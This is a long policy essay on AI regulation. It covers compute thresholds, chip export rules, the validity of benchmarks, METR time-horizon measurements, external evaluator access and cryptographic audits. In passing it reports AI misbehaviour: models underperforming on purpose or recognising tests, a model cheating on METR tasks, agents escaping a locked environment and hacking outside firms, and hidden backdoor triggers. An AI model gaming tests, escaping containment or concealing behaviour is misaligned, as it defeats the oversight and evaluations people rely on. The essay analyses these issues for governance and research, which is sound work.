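If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference with ten times as much inference. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and choosing the weights is hard. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute could vary by task. Trying a thousand times probably helps more with a mathematical proof, where software can recognise a correct answer, than with advice that nobody can check quickly.

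A legislator would also have to decide whose inference compute to count. The developer knows how much compute training used, but users choose how long to let a model work. A company that hosts its model could report the most compute it allows per request. An open-weight model has no such limit, since anyone with enough chips can run it for as long as they like.

A rule could instead apply to anyone who has more than a set amount of computing infrastructure, an option that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) mentions. The same infrastructure can be used to train models or to run them, so the rule would cover inference without anyone having to estimate it. But it would also cover data centres that do nothing dangerous, so someone would still have to work out what the machines are doing.

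### How long a fixed line lasts

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If the required amount halves every *h* months, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today will fall to a threshold *T* after

*h* × log₂(*C*/*T*) months.

If a capability now takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute it requires must halve about 1.9 times to fall to a threshold of 10²⁵. That would take about 15 months with a halving time of eight months, and about 31 months with a halving time of sixteen. Both halving times are assumptions for illustration, but the difference in results shows why regulators need good estimates of algorithmic progress. These estimates should be specific to the capabilities that worry regulators, because a technique that reduces the compute needed for general prediction may reduce the compute needed for hacking by a different amount.

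Meanwhile, bigger budgets and cheaper chips are pushing ordinary models past the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

People who agree that a threshold is outdated may want to move it in opposite directions. Someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should want to lower it as algorithms improve, while someone who wants to regulate only the leading models should want to raise it as training runs grow. The AI Act is closer to the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. Article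 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. So a model could become exempt because its rivals had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before.

Frequent updates also make planning harder, because a company preparing a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Legislators could write a formula into the law, for instance setting the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, but one company's secret or unusually wasteful run could then distort the threshold for everyone.

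### Alternatives and combinations

The table compares compute with other measures a law could use. Its entries on avoidance are judgements about what a determined company might try.

| Measure | When a developer knows it | Cost of measuring it | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Distil a larger model, or rely on more inference |
| Measured capability | During or after training | High, and it needs skilled testers | Make the model underperform on the test |
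| Revenue or AI spending | When the accounts are ready | Low, since accounts already exist | Put the work in a separate company |
| Number of users | After release | Low for a hosted model, high for open weights | Distribute the model through resellers |

Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, provided the tests are good enough. Revenue and spending show which companies can afford to comply, but a new laboratory with rich investors may have a dangerous model and almost no revenue. The number of users indicates how far an ordinary fault would spread, and reach is one source of systemic risk under the AI Act. But user numbers are a poor guide to misuse, since one capable user can do a lot of damage, and they aren't available in time for duties that a company has to meet before release.

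Lawmakers can join measures such as compute and revenue with "and" or with "or", and the two have very different effects. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue, so a company can avoid them by staying below either threshold. The EU's scheme is closer to an "or", since it covers a model that crosses the compute threshold or that the Commission designates. This is harder to avoid, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in 2026, would reserve its full licensing scheme for developers with very large revenue and AI spending. The bill is among the proposals that have yet to become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

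### Whether compute is good enough as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. She argues that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Distillation and extra compute at inference both support her argument, because each can make a model more capable with little or no increase in its counted training compute.

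Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* says that laws use compute thresholds mainly because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance for closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that compute should not directly determine whether a risk is acceptable. On this view, regulators use the compute count only to choose which models to examine with better and more expensive tools.

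The defence works well for models above the threshold but less well for those below it. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU can contest the result. There may be nobody checking the models below it. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if the Commission hears about them, and for that it relies partly on alerts from a panel of scientists. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against a law that has a threshold and no other way of finding dangerous models.

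Researchers could help determine how much this matters by testing a sample of models from both sides of the compute threshold for a particular dangerous capability, then reporting what share of the models with that capability the threshold missed. They would have to repeat the study regularly and include distilled models, which the threshold is most likely to miss. If the share were small, compute would be a decent filter despite its weak link to risk. If it were large and growing, lowering the threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to cover the distilled models would also cover many harmless ones.

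### Which chips an export rule should name

Export controls, which restrict chips before anyone has trained a model, raise a similar problem. Reuel and colleagues call such controls a "blunt instrument" and name four chip properties worth studying. Throughput is the number of operations a chip can do per second. Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read from that memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data, which matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips.

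The October 2022 American rule restricted a chip only if it reached the limits for both throughput and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia's A100 reached both. To make the A800, Nvidia kept the A100's throughput and reduced its interconnect bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit. As with other "and" rules, lowering one property was enough to make the chip legal. The October 2023 update stopped using interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict.

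Chinese buyers still found the A800 worth buying, but its sales do not measure how much the slower interconnect hindered training, because those buyers could no longer get the A100. Engineers could measure this by training the same model on clusters that differ in one property at a time and recording the extra time and cost. A property is a good candidate for the rule if reducing it makes AI training much more expensive but leaves the chip useful to gamers and physics laboratories.

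Comparisons should be between clusters rather than single chips, because a buyer who cannot get powerful chips may buy more of the weaker ones. Reuel and colleagues call this slicing and list its effect on efficiency and cost as an open problem. They ask the same about training a model across distant sites. If either adds little cost, a limit on each chip delays a well-funded developer less than one would expect from the chip's specifications.

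The best property to regulate also depends on how developers train their models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* observes that reinforcement learning requires fewer parameter updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread over many sites. It also involves generating a lot of text, which is often limited by the speed of reading from memory. As developers do more reinforcement learning, interconnect becomes a worse property to regulate and memory bandwidth a better one. Manufacturers will respond to any new limit as Nvidia did, so researchers testing a proposed rule should also estimate the performance of the best chip that could be designed to fall just below the limit.

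## Questions about what a test result shows

A compute threshold only selects models for closer examination, which consists mostly of evaluations. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires models with systemic risk to be evaluated with standardised methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Reuel and colleagues observe that nobody has settled how to run these evaluations thoroughly and reliably, and that no test exists for some risks.

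Suppose a developer reports that its model answers fewer virology questions correctly than a trained virologist does, and a regulator wants to know whether releasing the model would make a biological attack more likely. To answer that from the score, the regulator has to assume that the questions measure the skill an attacker would need, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model had not seen the answers in its training data. It also has to assume that the model will behave with real users as it did in the test, and that its help would change what those users can accomplish. Some of these assumptions, if false, make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous, so the regulator can't simply add a safety margin to the score.

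### Whether the test measures the ability it names

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is claimed to measure. Psychologists have worried about this for decades because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles presenting the benchmarks offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed.

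Researchers can check validity by comparing how tests rank models. Two tests of the same ability should put models in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests, which suggests that the two labels do not mark separate abilities. Safety tests labelled bias, refusal or safety detection often disagreed with other tests under the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

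BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a test's label can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score follow rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. They also note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly improved at reading comprehension.

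Desai and colleagues interpret the weak agreement among safety tests cautiously. A concept such as bias may have several parts, and two good tests can then disagree because they measure different ones. This is still a problem for regulators, because a rule that requires "a bias evaluation" lets each company choose among tests that would rank its model quite differently.

### Whether testers drew out the full ability

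When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on how harmful a model could be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that testers may underestimate a model because they allow it less inference compute, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

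The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a tester who tries once will almost always record a failure. A user who tries 100 times and can recognise a correct answer has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting one.

To measure how often evaluations miss things, Reuel and colleagues suggest using "model organisms", small models deliberately built to have a particular property. Evaluators would test a set of models without knowing which ones had the property, and the share they caught would indicate how thorough their method was. This works poorly for abilities that only the most capable models have, because nobody can build a small model with such an ability. Evaluators could also study a model's internal workings instead of its answers, but Reuel and colleagues describe that approach as largely untested in practice.

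### Whether the model had seen the answers

Contamination, meaning that test items or their solutions were in the training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. The best-documented case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The model receives a program's code and a description of a bug, then writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove flawed problems from an earlier benchmark, and it became a standard measure of progress.

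OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular name for a function that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

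The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

But some models apparently did have inside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Faulty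 tests had therefore lowered the scores while memory had raised them, and nobody can say how large either effect was.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80%, then at least 10% of the tasks were broken and the model still passed them. Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro accepted incomplete fixes. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such faults because it examined only problems that a model often failed.

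The company that ran these audits has an interest in how people score its models, although it published its method and several examples. The audits also concern programming, where software can check the answers. Tests of persuasion or dangerous biology lack that check, and few have had this much scrutiny.

### From good behaviour in a test to harm in the world

Models can sometimes recognise a test, so a regulator cannot assume that a model that behaves well in testing will behave the same way with customers. Even when a model does not recognise the test, the conditions are often too artificial for the results to predict much.

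In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could put them beyond human control, such as strategic deception. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess this risk. Three authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last point. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Evidence about the most dangerous abilities may always come from artificial settings, because nobody could responsibly let a model try to spread across the real internet to find out whether it can.

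The last assumption is that a model's abilities would change what people can do. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, and many people have inferred that the models could help a novice do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

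Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or making success 2.6 times as likely.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, according to a standard sample-size calculation (80% power, two-sided 5% test).

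Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a model they chose after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

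The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests overstated how much these models helped novices in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the models date from mid-2025, participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### What a clean result proves

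The same statistical problem affects simpler tests. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, meaning that a model that fails on 1% of such requests would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. If users sent a million such requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Where even one failure would be a catastrophe, this kind of testing cannot provide enough assurance on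 its own.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and the test items are a random sample of what the model will encounter in use. Test items rarely meet these conditions. If the 300 requests are 10 scenarios with 30 rewordings of each, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the testers have run only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

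Choosing test items non-randomly causes a different error. Suppose 5% of dangerous requests are in languages other than English, and a model fails on 20% of those but never fails in English. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but an English-only test will find no failures, however long it runs. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, while 39.3% relied at least partly on convenient data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Random sampling is hard partly because nobody has a list of possible inputs to sample from or knows in advance which ones people will send. Reuel and colleagues calculate that GPT-2, an early language model, could receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just 20 tokens, more than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe.

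A test of random requests can miss failures that an attacker would find by searching. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 300 random phrasings has about a 3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who uses software to try 30,000 phrasings has about a 95% chance, and can then reuse the successful phrasing or share it. The bound applies to the average failure rate on requests like those in the test, and an attacker's requests are very different. Testers can also search for failures, as they already do with automated red-teaming, but Reuel and colleagues describe the existing tools as expensive, crude and dependent on human guidance. They list how to measure the thoroughness of such a search as an open question.

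### When the test runs out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to express their ability in a unit anyone can understand. It gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is often misread as how long the model itself can keep running.

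By spring 2026 the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. With so few long tasks, success or failure on one or two of them can change the estimate a lot.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, so the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

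| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The scoring rules measure slightly different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how well the model does the task as intended, which matters to an employer. But a model that cheats may also have been able to do the task honestly, so the low figure could understate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

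METR later lengthened the scale in an update published on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

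This partly answers an objection from the technology writer Ramez Naam. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data that OpenAI and Google have released to argue that the horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. He says this happens because benchmark designers need tasks with a clear pass or fail, which excludes much of the mess of ordinary work. He credits METR with working on the problem. A regulator should in any case read a time horizon as a measure of performance on tasks that resemble METR's.

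### Predicting the next model

Tests take time, and regulators want some warning before a dangerous model exists, which they can most simply get by extending a trend. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months, so it would grow eightfold in a year. METR's standard method gives GPT-5.6 Sol a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, also a factor of eight, so the uncertainty about what one model can do today is as large as a year of expected progress.

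Forecasts over one small step in development can still work, but their quality depends on how well the forecaster knows what the developer has changed. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or through models copying themselves outside human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350), which was on trend. It also concluded that the new model had no changes in architecture, training incentives or available tools that would affect the risk.

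Trends can also speed up. METR spent nearly three months in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, progress that the old trend predicted would take a year takes six months. METR cautions that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain.

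Overall trends are a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the task, so a test that records only complete success gives late warning. Recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory, gives earlier warning and gets more information from a small study. Researchers could find out how far ahead forecasts of such abilities are reliable by publishing predictions for specific tasks before each new model is released, then scoring them.

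### When many agents interact

Most evaluations test one model at a time. Companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, and these agents may interact. Reuel and colleagues warn that a group of agents may show abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls evaluation in settings where agents interact "underdeveloped".

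Test results for single agents are not enough to predict how well agents will perform together. Suppose one agent checks another's work, and each misses 1% of serious errors. If they miss errors independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and overlook the same things, one in 100 does, because the second agent catches nothing the first missed. Pozniak and Sania raise a similar concern that ministries and allied countries buying from the same few suppliers may all make the same mistake at once.

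An experiment could give the same task to one agent, to several copies of it, and to a mixed group from different developers, while varying what the agents can say to each other. Choosing which groups to test is difficult because ten different agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even with the same task and tools. Courts and insurers will also want to know which agent caused a loss. Researchers could rerun a recorded failure with one agent replaced to see whether the loss still occurs, but agents' behaviour varies between runs, so a single rerun would prove little. Reuel and colleagues list tracing responsibility in this way as an open problem.

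### Whether weak tests are better than none

Critics of pre-release testing say it creates false assurance, because a company can choose a favourable benchmark, run it briefly and present the result as evidence of safety. OpenAI itself makes part of this argument when it says that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the documents in which developers argue that a system is safe enough to use.

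Defenders reply that the alternative is to release models with even less information. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluations, but say they intend the opposite. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better tests and oppose both dismissing the risk and short-term alarm.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a model passes a test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and has a test that detects the ability 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.08/0.88, or about 9%. The pass is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A weak test like this is therefore a reasonable basis for adding precautions but a poor one for removing them. If the regulator would otherwise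 have allowed the release without conditions, the test can only help, because it will sometimes catch a dangerous model. If the regulator would otherwise have required strong safeguards and waives them because of the pass, the test may leave the public worse off.

No existing method can prove that a model is safe, so a regulator cannot reasonably demand such proof. The regulator can require a developer to state exactly what claim each test supports, how the testers chose the items, how many independent trials they ran, and what failure rates are consistent with the result. The developer should also say how many attempts, what tools and how much inference compute the model had. Tests should include some items that the developer has never published, and reviewers should examine a sample of passes as well as failures. If the model cheated, the regulator should see the score under each plausible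 scoring rule.

Before a study with human participants, the regulator and the developer should agree on the smallest effect that would change the decision, and the study should be large enough to detect it. If a government had decided in advance that a doubling of novices' success would justify extra safeguards, it would have known before reading the results that a trial with nine successes could not establish whether success had doubled.

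## Questions about checking what developers say

A regulator who asks whether the test questions were in a model's training data usually has to take the developer's word for it. Letting an outsider check the relevant records would help, but the developer often wants to keep them private. Training methods are trade secrets, logs contain customers' conversations, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

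The evidence needed to check a developer's claim is sometimes information the developer wants to keep secret. To find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, an outsider needs to see the training tasks and how the developer scored them, which a rival would like to copy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past reviews who said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The technical question is how to confirm a claim while revealing as little else as possible.

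### What each level of access can test

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the model, such as source code and training data. The claims in the last column are illustrative.

| Access | What the outsider can do | A claim it can help test |
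|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The model refuses a given set of dangerous requests |
| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token, and fine-tune the model | A little retraining does not bring out a dangerous ability |
| White-box | Examine all the weights, and the signals inside the model as it runs | The model does not internally register that it is being tested |
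| Outside-the-box | Read training records, code and internal test results, and in some arrangements interview staff | The developer reported all its results, including the bad ones |

Black-box testing is weakest when the developer claims that something is absent. One such claim is that a model has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 300 million years to try them all. A tester with the model's weights can search more efficiently but may still not find the trigger.

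But the weights reveal little about the model's history. A company could hand over every weight and still leave an embarrassing test result out of its report. Only the company's records and staff can reveal the omission, and records are more convincing if the outsider chooses which ones to read.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the full model but cannot copy its parameters. This protects the parameters better than handing them over, but someone still has to check that the results outsiders take away do not contain parts of the model.

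The names of the access levels are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system, without any of the model's internals. A company could promise a regulator "grey-box access" and deliver something different from what the regulator expected, so a contract or law should list the items that the access includes.

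### What evaluators have received

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reports that outside access is often limited to black-box queries and remains at the developer's discretion. METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, has had more access than most. It received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025. In early 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

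Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a larger pilot. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, which reveals no secrets, a reader cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main finding.

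Evaluators also need time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped a locked environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. How far an investigator can trust one AI system to read another's logs is an open technical question, and wider access will make it more pressing.

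### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

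The right to publish became contentious. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control, and that Anthropic would not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

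Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

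OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will have six people spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

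In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. According to Apollo's account of the terms, which he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

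The critics are right that an approved list of colleagues is not employee-like access, but the assessors do get far more than black-box queries. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), depending on what each assessment needs. That may be enough for Apollo to test the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. Apollo will also test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is harder to support with a selection of records. If OpenAI chooses the records, Apollo can say only that it found no attempts in what it was shown. If the assessors instead draw 3,000 records at random and find no attempts, and would have recognised any, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one record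 in 1,000 contains one.

Funding is a further difficulty. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm, for embedded evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics still question its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should cover embedded evaluators. A law could let a public body choose the evaluators, which would address some of these complaints better than a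 voluntary scheme can.

### A verifiable audit, step by step

Even when evaluators have good access, the public has to trust them and cannot tell whether the model it uses is the one they tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that replaces some of this trust with cryptography.

It relies on two existing technologies. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the weights, so a company can publish the fingerprint of a secret model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The processor can sign a statement of exactly which program is running there, using a key that never leaves the chip.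 *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this gives an outsider proof of what is running without inspecting the machine directly. This approach also requires much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical way to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

The audit then works as follows:

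1. The developer commits to a model by publishing its fingerprint. (In the prototype, the protected hardware computes the fingerprint and publishes it with the result.)
2. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test. The developer sends the encrypted model to the protected hardware and the auditor sends the encrypted test, after each has checked a signed statement of what software is running there. Neither sees the other's material.
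3. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The record goes into a public log.
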